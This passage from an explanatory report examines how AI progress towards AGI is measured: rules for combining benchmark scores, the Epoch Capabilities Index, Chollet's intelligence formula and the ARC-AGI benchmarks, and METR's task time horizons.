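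The successor gains three points on the average and more than 30 on the area under the curve. The larger gain would be right if the lack of a lasting memory held back nearly everything else GPT-5 did. Fourati argues that it probably does, because complex systems are often limited by their weakest part, and because people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others. The second reason is weak, because a correlation between abilities in people doesn't show that a low score in one makes the others less useful. Somebody who could no longer form lasting memories but had full marks for everything else would average 90 per cent, but would score about 25 on the geometric mean with the smaller floor. The lower figure may be a fair guide to how well that person would manage a new job, but not to how well they would explain a poem.

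Fourati also points out that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, are closer to its area of 24 per cent than to its average. Two versions of the model scored about 18 and 10 per cent. This is weak support for using the area, because the percentage on any benchmark depends on how hard its designers made the questions. With easier puzzles, the scores would have been closer to the average.

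The rule for combining scores can change how systems rank as well as their overall scores. Fourati applies his measure to 17 benchmark results that Google DeepMind published for four models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averages 58.2 per cent on them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 56.5. On the harmonic mean, Claude leads by about 17 to 11. More than half of that gap comes from one set of very hard contest maths problems, on which Claude scored 1.6 per cent and GPT-5.1 scored 1.0.

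### What the lowest score hides

The strictest rule is to report only the lowest score, which suits tasks that need every ability at once. *General intelligence test* comes close to this rule because it requires never behaving stupidly in a new environment. However, one commenter notes that people fail at ordinary tasks such as finding a typo in a web page's code.

The minimum is currently almost useless for measuring progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero, although GPT-5 gained 31 points in other abilities. The minimum rises only when the weakest ability improves, and only until another ability becomes the weakest.

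Using the minimum also makes measurement error look like a weakness. Suppose a system's true level is 80 on all ten abilities, and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average score will be close to 80, but the lowest will typically be about 72. With 100 abilities, the lowest would typically be about 67, so a more thorough test would make the same system look worse.

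A related problem with any strict rule is that the result depends on how finely somebody divides the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70 per cent for on-the-spot reasoning. When Fourati recalculates this score from its five parts, it falls to 19 per cent with a weighted geometric mean and to between 5 and 6 per cent with an unweighted one. It falls because GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, even though adaptation is worth one point in the whole AGI Score. Almost any person would score zero on something if the list of abilities were long enough.

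A better approach would be to set a minimum score for each ability that matters, justify each minimum separately, and publish the minimums beside the average. Fourati recommends reporting the average together with the area under the curve, and accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

### Choosing the weights

Weighting the ten abilities equally is itself a judgement about what matters. If each ability could count for anything between 5 and 15 per cent, GPT-5's first-version total could be as low as 45 or as high as 71. The low total comes from giving the most weight to its five worst abilities, and the high total from giving the most weight to its five best.

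Weights also matter within an ability. In auditory processing, *A Definition of AGI* gives four points for transcribing speech, three for the quality of the voice, and one each for recognising the sounds in words, keeping a rhythm and judging music. GPT-5 scored 60 per cent with these weights, but would have scored 33 per cent if the five parts had counted equally.

Some comparisons hold under any choice of weights. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no set of weights, and no exponent in Fourati's formula, puts GPT-4 ahead. These choices change only the size of the gap. When each of two systems is better at something, a claim that one is ahead should include the range of weights for which it is true.

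A plain average can also give some subjects more weight than anyone intended. If nine out of 20 benchmarks test mathematics, mathematics makes up 45 per cent of the total. Overlapping questions within a benchmark can have the same effect. The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* describes work by Siska and colleagues, who found that models tend to get certain questions right or wrong together, and that allowing for this can change the rankings on major benchmarks.

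### Estimating ability from incomplete results

Averages are also hard to compare in practice because developers rarely test all their models on the same benchmarks. A 2023 model may have results only on benchmarks that are now saturated, and a 2026 model only on benchmarks that did not exist in 2023, so their averages would measure different things.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people at the same time. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI and colleagues adapt it to whole benchmarks:

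expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. In the original theory, the formula gives the chance of answering one question correctly. A model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty scores 73 per cent if the slope is 1 and 88 per cent if it is 2.

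The formula lets us compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model scores 50 per cent on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 50 per cent on a hard one. A third model scores 88 per cent on the easy benchmark and 12 per cent on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model is two units above the easy benchmark and two units below the hard one. The hard benchmark is therefore four units more difficult than the easy one, and the new model is four units more capable than the old one.

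Ho and colleagues do this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations. They find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce those scores, without using the models' release dates or the computing power used to train them. The capability estimates still rise steadily over time, which is mild evidence that they measure something real.

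The estimates are least certain for the hardest benchmarks, which matter most for AGI. Most scores on them are very low and fall on the flat bottom of the curve, so the benchmarks' estimated difficulty is probably too high. Flaws in the data also affect the estimates. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, and wrong answers in a benchmark's key lower its maximum score below 100 per cent, which the formula does not allow for.

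### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of these estimates as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the numbers rescaled to make them easier to read. Its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* give these values for models that led the index:

| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
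| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra scores 17 points higher than GPT-5. That gain is about 70 per cent of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and it took less than half the time. The index can measure gains like these because it does not saturate when any one benchmark does, as long as people keep adding harder ones.

The index cannot show that one model is twice as capable as another. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, because the differences would stay the same. So would doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope. The data fit all these versions equally well, so Ho and colleagues had to choose the zero and the unit. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has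 2.65, which is 66 per cent higher. On the published index, GPT-5 is only 19 per cent higher. Neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is, because both depend on where the zero was set.

No value on the index stands for AGI either. The calculation uses only AI models' benchmark scores, so it doesn't show where people would fall on the index. A researcher could give the same benchmarks to a group of people and estimate their position as if they were another model. However, a typical graduate would probably do much better than the formula predicts on visual puzzles and much worse on advanced questions from a dozen sciences, so the position would depend mostly on how many benchmarks of each kind were in the set. A model could also pass that point and still lack an ability that none of the benchmarks tests. Ho and colleagues suspect that their set leans towards mathematics and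 reasoning.

A claim that progress is speeding up depends on the scale having equal intervals. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. Stretching the scale unevenly could make that change of pace larger or smaller. The apparent acceleration could also be due to chance. When the researchers ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected acceleration in 38 per cent of cases on average, so they recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

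### Is there one ability behind the scores?

The index assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is not true, but they adopt the assumption to see how well the simplest version works. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for an average of 81 per cent of the variation between models. The researchers also used these scores to fit the formula, so the figure measures how well one number summarises the results rather than how well it predicts new ones.

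The exceptions follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models do better than expected on a programming benchmark and worse on one that asks models to identify places from pictures, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the reverse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data in 2025 with principal components analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. He found one that resembled general capability and another, which he called "Claudiness", that combined strong programming with weaker vision and mathematics.

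Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a single general factor. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a 2025 preprint by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, attributes such differences to changes in the models being tested. Human populations are fairly stable, but developers keep replacing AI models, so the factors can change with each new group.

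Even a stable general factor might not be general intelligence. In the title of their article, Ilić and Gignac ask whether the pattern indicates AGI or "achievement", meaning acquired knowledge and skill. The pattern could also arise because larger models are better at most things, or because developers train their models on much of the same material.

Suppose that programming and translation scores each have a correlation of 0.9 with model size. If they are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the observed correlation is instead 0.85, the correlation among models of the same size is (0.85 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or only about 0.21. A study that mixes tiny models with huge ones will therefore tend to find a large general factor. The factor is smaller among frontier models. Ho and colleagues estimate that the top ten were within about 0.2 units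 of one another, a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so differences in specialisation matter relatively more.

However, size does not raise every ability equally. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while training it to reason in steps before answering improved logic, mathematics and the ability to pick out relevant information, even in fairly small models. If one underlying ability were responsible for everything, we would expect knowledge and these other abilities to rise together. The same training also seemed to improve answers to questions about other people's thoughts and feelings. That would be evidence of an ability with wide effects, but the result is based on only about 300 questions.

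Shared training data is harder to rule out. If most developers collect the same textbooks, programming forums and exam papers, a model trained on more of this material will do better in many subjects, whether or not skill in one subject helps with another. Many models are also modified copies of others or learned from their output, so testing 100 models provides much less information than testing 100 unrelated people. Developers could separate the explanations by training several copies of one model, giving each copy extra material in a different subject, and testing every copy in all the subjects. If extra chemistry material also made a copy better at legal reasoning, the link between the two subjects would not come only from shared data.

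### Predicting results on new tasks

A combined score doesn't need to correspond to a real ability if it makes good predictions. Ho and colleagues checked theirs against time horizons, a separate measure based on how long tasks take people. They used about 60 per cent of the models to work out the relationship and the rest to test it. The combined score accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in time horizon (measured on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62 per cent for individual benchmarks. This supports pooling, though the two measures would appear to predict each other anyway because both rise with each generation of models.

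Predicting success on a particular task is much harder, and a single number fails at it. If all we know is that a model scored 80 per cent on a benchmark, our best guess is that it has an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, easy or hard. Zhou and colleagues tried to do better by rating both models and questions on 18 separate scales.

They wrote a rubric for each scale, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning or knowledge of natural science, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. GPT-4o then used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people (average correlation 0.86). A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time on questions that are no more demanding on any other scale.

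In one of their illustrations, a system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's profile predicts failure, because the question requires level 4 of the second ability and the system is at level 2. A comparison of totals would predict success, because the system's levels add up to 9 and the question's add up to 5.

Abilities measured this way depend less on the mix of questions. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, answered 62 per cent of the questions that mainly tested natural science, and its ability was 4.3. If testers added many copies of the hardest questions, its percentage would fall below 40 but its ability would still be 4.3. Differences in difficulty also help to explain why reports disagree about whether AI systems can reason. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, the same model can score above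 90 per cent on one "reasoning" test and below 15 per cent on a more demanding one.

Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program for each of 15 language models to estimate the chance that the model would answer a question correctly. Each program used the question's 18 demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer was to guess. The researchers compared these programs with a version of Llama that they had trained to make the same predictions from the question's text, and with a simpler program that used an average of numerical codes for the words.

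The table reports AUROC, a standard measure of success. It is the chance that the program gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to a randomly chosen question that the model got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The figures are averages across the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones.

| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
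|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Llama trained on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Codes for the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| The model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On familiar tasks, predictions from the demand levels were no better than Llama's at telling successes from failures, but they gained an advantage that grew as the questions became less familiar. They were also better calibrated, meaning that when they gave a group of questions a 70 per cent chance of success, the model got close to 70 per cent right. Their typical error was one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks, compared with four and twelve for Llama.

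This is good evidence that a profile of abilities can predict more than a total. The result is less impressive than Microsoft's claim of about 88 per cent accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the preprint, the AUROC for GPT-4o is 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones, and AUROC is not the share of correct predictions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* appeared in Nature in April 2026.

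The predictions were also weaker for the strongest model. For o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think predictions get worse on new benchmarks mainly because their questions do not cover enough combinations of demands. They also blame a shortage of very hard questions, since a program cannot learn where a model fails if the model rarely fails. Any measure of progress towards AGI will run short of hard questions with each new generation of systems. Zhou and colleagues propose adding harder and more varied questions, and a second set of rubrics that would split the top level into levels 5 to 10. The lower levels would stay the same so that old and new results can be compared.

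## Tests built from tasks the system has not seen

None of these ways of combining scores accounts for how a system earned them. A student who works out how to solve a new kind of equation can get the same mark as one who has memorised thousands of worked solutions. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that intelligence lies in the first student's ability to learn and that the mark alone cannot show it. He proposed a formula for measuring this ability and a set of puzzles for testing it, which became the first ARC-AGI benchmark.

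### How developers buy skill

Chollet, then at Google, observed that developers can make a system as skilled at a task as they like by writing knowledge of the task into it or giving it more training data. Neither method necessarily makes the system better at tasks they did not prepare it for. A strong human chess player must have learned the game, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. A chess program can play just as well without being able to learn anything else. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

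Chollet has some sympathy with critics who stop accepting a task as evidence of intelligence once a machine masters it, because he thinks the intelligence was in the engineers who built the machine. In his view, success at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, runs the tests. It similarly defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* rejects the popular definition based on automating most economically valuable work, because that definition measures skill rather than how efficiently a system acquires it. A system that did every existing office job, but needed a million examples to learn a new one, could be an AGI by the popular definition but not by ARC Prize's.

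### Chollet's formula

Chollet describes intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills". Priors are whatever relevant knowledge the system has before it starts to learn. In symbols:

*I* = average over all tasks of [ω × θ × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value of reaching it.
- *C* is one possible course of training, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum includes only the courses after which the system reaches the required skill, so a system that sometimes fails to learn gets a lower score.
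- *GD* is the generalisation difficulty. It is the share of the shortest solution that a learner could not get from its initial knowledge and the simplest program that fits the training examples.
- *P* stands for priors, the share of the shortest solution that the system's initial state already supplies.
- *E* is experience, the amount of relevant new information that the system receives during training, also relative to the length of the solution. If a slow learner needs the same lesson several times, each repetition counts, so *E* can be more than 1.

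Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits both is that negative numbers are false and positive numbers are true. The next point, −0.1, is "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one labels it correctly. If the simplest rule from training is always good enough, the generalisation difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

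Suppose three systems learn an unfamiliar card game until each wins 80 per cent of its games. Each always reaches this level, and the value ω is 1. The other figures are invented.

| System | Skill (θ) | Generalisation difficulty (*GD*) | Priors (*P*) | Experience (*E*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| Slow learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.20 |
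| Mostly pre-programmed | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

All three systems win equally often, but their scores differ. The slow learner needed six times as much experience as the fast learner and scored a quarter as high. The pre-programmed system needed the least experience but scored lowest, because its developers had already supplied 90 per cent of the solution.

Nobody has computed *GD*, *P* or *E* for a real AI system on a realistic task. All three depend on the shortest program that solves the task, and no general method can find it. Universal intelligence can't be calculated for the same reason. Testers can measure skill, but they have to choose the value of each task. Chollet accepts that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors.

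He does not claim that his definition is the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence. We would probably call a judge intelligent for her decisions even if she had learned the law slowly. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests. If testers cannot calculate priors and experience, they can try to hold them constant by using tasks that need very little knowledge and giving everyone the same few examples.

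### Puzzles on a grid

Chollet's original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, tests systems on tasks they have not seen. Each task has a handful of examples, and each example is a pair of coloured grids with up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. A hidden rule, such as filling in every enclosed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

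The tasks assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from birth or acquire very early. This includes small numbers, simple geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. The tasks contain no words or learned symbols, such as arrows. Every task has a different rule, so memorising the answer to one does not solve another.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, often with several steps. ARC Prize tested it on more than 400 people without special training. They took about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with about 30 seconds for the first version. According to AI Engineer's account of a talk by ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, the team rented computers and tested people in person to keep the tasks secret. By the same account, the group as a whole solved every task, but no one person had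 to solve them all.

### Games without instructions

The first two versions of ARC-AGI give the test-taker all the necessary information at the start. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a third version, a set of small turn-based games with no stated instructions, rules or goals. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It must work out what each action does and what counts as winning. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

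The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how the foundation built and tested 135 of these games. Twenty-five are public, and the other 110 are private, harder and deliberately different from the public ones. To check that two games were different enough, the designers tested whether one program could solve both in less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. This test is a rough, practical counterpart to the program lengths in Chollet's formula.

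For the human baseline, 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, for up to 30 minutes, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The designers considered including a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games is therefore true of people as a group, because a game could be included even if eight of the ten people who tried it failed.

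The score for each level is (*h*/*a*)², where *a* is the number of actions the AI system takes and *h* is the human baseline. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so people who failed it have no effect. Squaring the ratio reduces the reward for trying everything until something works, and testers stop a system that takes more than five times the human median. A system that beats the baseline earns a small bonus, which can offset weaker levels in the same game but cannot make up for a level the system failed to complete.

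Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the game's score and the last 5/15. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

Counting actions brings the test closer to Chollet's formula, because each action is a piece of experience the player chose to collect. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expected it to allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency between people and AI. However, the score doesn't measure how much a system computes between actions, and Chollet listed computing time and energy in 2019 as other forms of efficiency worth measuring. People would still be far ahead on a score based on cost. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000 to test on 55 games, or roughly $475 per game. People received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each one they solved, or about $20 per game.

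### How the scores rose

The table gives some of the main results. The first two are for programs that competitors built for the test, and the later ones are for general-purpose models.

| Version | Date | System | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | about 20 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Competition entry | 53.5 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | about 3 |
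| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |

ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult the longest. Its scores remained low for years while language models grew enormously, then rose quickly once developers trained models to reason in steps before answering. ARC-AGI-2 was also hard for those models when Chollet, Knoop and colleagues described it in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), but scores rose from about 3 per cent to above 90 per cent in 14 months.

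Scores on the third version rose even faster. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, noted that GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43 per cent three months before GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, and that the benchmark would be saturated by the end of 2026 if the trend continued. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported Opus 5's score later in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then gave Astra's score as 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, although the model scored 99.9 per cent with a different one. EconoTimes (2026) still gave both figures on 28 October, and ARC Prize does not appear to have released a fourth version by then.

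### What the percentages measure

In July 2026, Opus 5 scored 97.5, 90.4 and 30.2 per cent on the three versions. Each score depends on how hard the designers made the tasks, so none of them measures how far Opus 5 had progressed towards AGI. ARC Prize aims for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", so scores on each version start near zero by design. Similarly, if a teacher based every new exam on the topics a student had failed in the last one, the student's marks would start low each time, however much the student had learned.

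Equal score gains on a single version can also reflect different amounts of improvement. A system that completes every level of ARC-AGI-3 with four times as many actions as the human baseline scores 6.25 per cent. If its developers halve the number of actions, the score rises by 18.75 points to 25 per cent, and if they halve it again, the score rises by 75 points to 100 per cent.

The score also combines how many games a system can play with how efficiently it plays them. A slow but general learner could score Opus 5's 30.2 per cent by finishing every game with about 1.8 times the human number of actions. A system with a jagged profile could get the same score by playing 30 per cent of the games perfectly and completing no levels in the rest. ARC Prize publishes results for individual games, which are much more informative than the total.

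Scores near zero are especially hard to interpret and give little basis for ranking systems. A system that completed only the tutorial level of every five-level game, with twice as many actions as the baseline, would score 1.7 per cent. The launch scores were all lower than that. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported Gemini 3.1 Pro in first place with 0.37 per cent and Opus 4.6 with 0.25, when the baseline was the second-best of the ten people. In April, ARC Prize published scores with the more lenient baseline described above, and Opus 4.6 led with 0.50 to Gemini's 0.40. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26 to 0.20 despite the more lenient baseline, so the new baseline cannot be the only reason for the changes.

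A score of 100 per cent is a demanding standard for one person. Somebody who finished every level with 25 per cent more actions than the baseline would score 64 per cent, about the same as Astra. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. If that had been true of all the levels in the 62.7 per cent run, the score would have been above 90 per cent, so the 96 per cent figure probably describes the run with the other harness or only the levels that Astra completed.

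### Whether the tasks are really new

These tests depend on the system not having practised for them. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a good benchmark should avoid tasks for which anyone can generate new data at will, and that testers should not use it on systems with more prior knowledge than the benchmark assumes. Read strictly, the second rule excludes every large language model. A reasonable defence of testing them anyway is that his formula counts only knowledge relevant to the task. For a grid puzzle, that includes having seen thousands of other grid puzzles, but not knowing the history of France.

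*ARC-AGI-3* gives some evidence that this happened with the first two versions. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or saying which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, so it had probably learned the code from ARC-AGI material in its training data. This doesn't mean that it had seen the secret tasks, but developers can make most of the secret set familiar without access to it, by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize believes that leading models benefited from something like this, deliberately or not.

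The private games in the third version are meant to be different enough from the public ones to prevent it. The evidence so far is mixed. ARC Prize credits Opus 5's result to better logical reasoning, and reports that it turned games into algebra, which testers had not seen a model do. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 did very well on a game with common mechanics, but worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, though his results don't show what data Anthropic used. If the ability to learn new skills had improved as much as the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest, we would expect a larger gain on Witness.

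Researchers also disagree about which ability the games test. *ARC-AGI-3* says that the main challenge is reasoning, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception affects the scores more than planning does. People see each screen as a picture, whereas a model may receive it as 4,096 numbers. Opus 4.6's score on one game rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent when researchers at Duke University gave it a special harness, and ARC Prize takes this as evidence that the model could perceive the grid. However, the harness let the model run code on earlier frames, which may have helped it find objects it could not pick out alone. A better check would be to give models a correct list of the objects on each screen, without any advice on strategy, and see how much their scores rise.

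Chollet's own standard for validity required a benchmark's designers to measure how well success on it predicts success on a range of real-world tasks. ARC Prize instead relies mainly on timing. ARC Prize (2025) claims that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark to pinpoint when AI moved beyond memorisation, in late 2024, and its later paper notes that useful coding agents followed. This supports the view that the puzzles measured something larger models did not automatically have. But a single episode cannot show whether a system with a higher ARC-AGI-3 score will learn an unfamiliar job faster.

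### Replacing a test once systems beat it

At the launch of the third version, Mike Knoop said that ARC Prize planned to release a new version each year up to the fifth, each aimed at the largest remaining gap between people and AI (TBPN Digest, *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3*, 2026). The foundation calls this the "residual gap" and says that it is a moving target by definition. According to *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025), high scores are a sign of progress towards AGI but do not show that a system is AGI.

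ARC Prize makes claims that can fail, although its practice of replacing each beaten test with a harder one could make its scepticism about AGI look unfalsifiable. It says in advance that beating ARC-AGI-3 means matching human action efficiency on average across the private games at first sight. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet said, before the scores went up, that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI. The best score then rose more than a hundredfold in under six months, so by his own account there has been real progress, though he did not say how much.

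Chollet gave a different criterion for AGI itself in December 2024, when he wrote about the results of OpenAI's o3 model. He said AGI will be here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Under this criterion, one such task is enough to refute the claim that a system is AGI. The claim that it is not AGI is much harder to refute, because if designers cannot think of such a task, a sceptic can say that they need more time or imagination. Unless somebody sets a limit on the search, only the claim that a system is AGI is falsifiable.

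A limit would be easy to specify. For example, three independent teams could have a year and a fixed budget to produce 100 tasks that at least eight out of ten untrained adults complete within 20 minutes. If a system completed fewer of them than the median adult, the claim that it is AGI would fail. Otherwise, the teams would have to accept the claim for that definition. The eight-out-of-ten requirement matters because, under ARC Prize's minimum of two, designers could probably keep finding tasks that a few people can do and a machine cannot, long after machines had become better learners than most people.

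The same procedure could produce a graded measure whose results can be compared across versions. The teams would write tasks without trying them on any AI system, keep all those that most people find easy, and record the share that the best system fails. Repeating this each year with new tasks and the same rules would show how quickly the share was falling. A fall from 40 per cent to 20 would mean that the best system was half as likely to fail a randomly chosen easy task. The measure would be less able to expose weaknesses than ARC Prize's tests, whose designers look for them on purpose.

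## Measuring by length of task and by paid work

A score of 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 means little to someone who has never seen the games. Other researchers measure AI systems with quantities that people already understand, such as how long a task takes a skilled person or how much paid work a system can do to a professional standard.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method, which has four steps.

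1. Time people on each task. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. Give the AI system the same tasks. METR puts the model in a harness with suitable tools, runs it six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating.
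3. Fit a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 per cent.

The curve has this formula:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person takes to do the task, *h* is the system's 50 per cent time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same S-shaped curve, but its difficulty estimates come from AI models' scores instead of from how long people take.

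On the original set of tasks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 per cent success and only 27 minutes for 80 per cent. These two values imply that *b* is about 0.41, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. The curve gives the following predictions.

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
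| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| About 52 hours | 20% |

Because the curve is shallow, small changes in the success rate produce large changes in the time horizon. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded on 60 per cent rather than 50 per cent of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, and had improved equally at other lengths, its time horizon would have doubled.

The two success rates can also give different impressions of progress. According to the LessWrong post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 per cent success and 25 minutes for 80 per cent. Opus 4.5's time horizon was therefore more than twice as long as GPT-5's at 50 per cent success, but only two minutes longer at 80 per cent. Chance may explain part of this difference, and METR finds very similar long-run trends at both rates.

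A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The system's chance of success varies among two-hour tasks rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts only tasks that can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

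### The trend so far

The 2025 paper put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster in recent years. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* gives METR's fitted doubling time as about 188 days over all years and 129 days since 2023.

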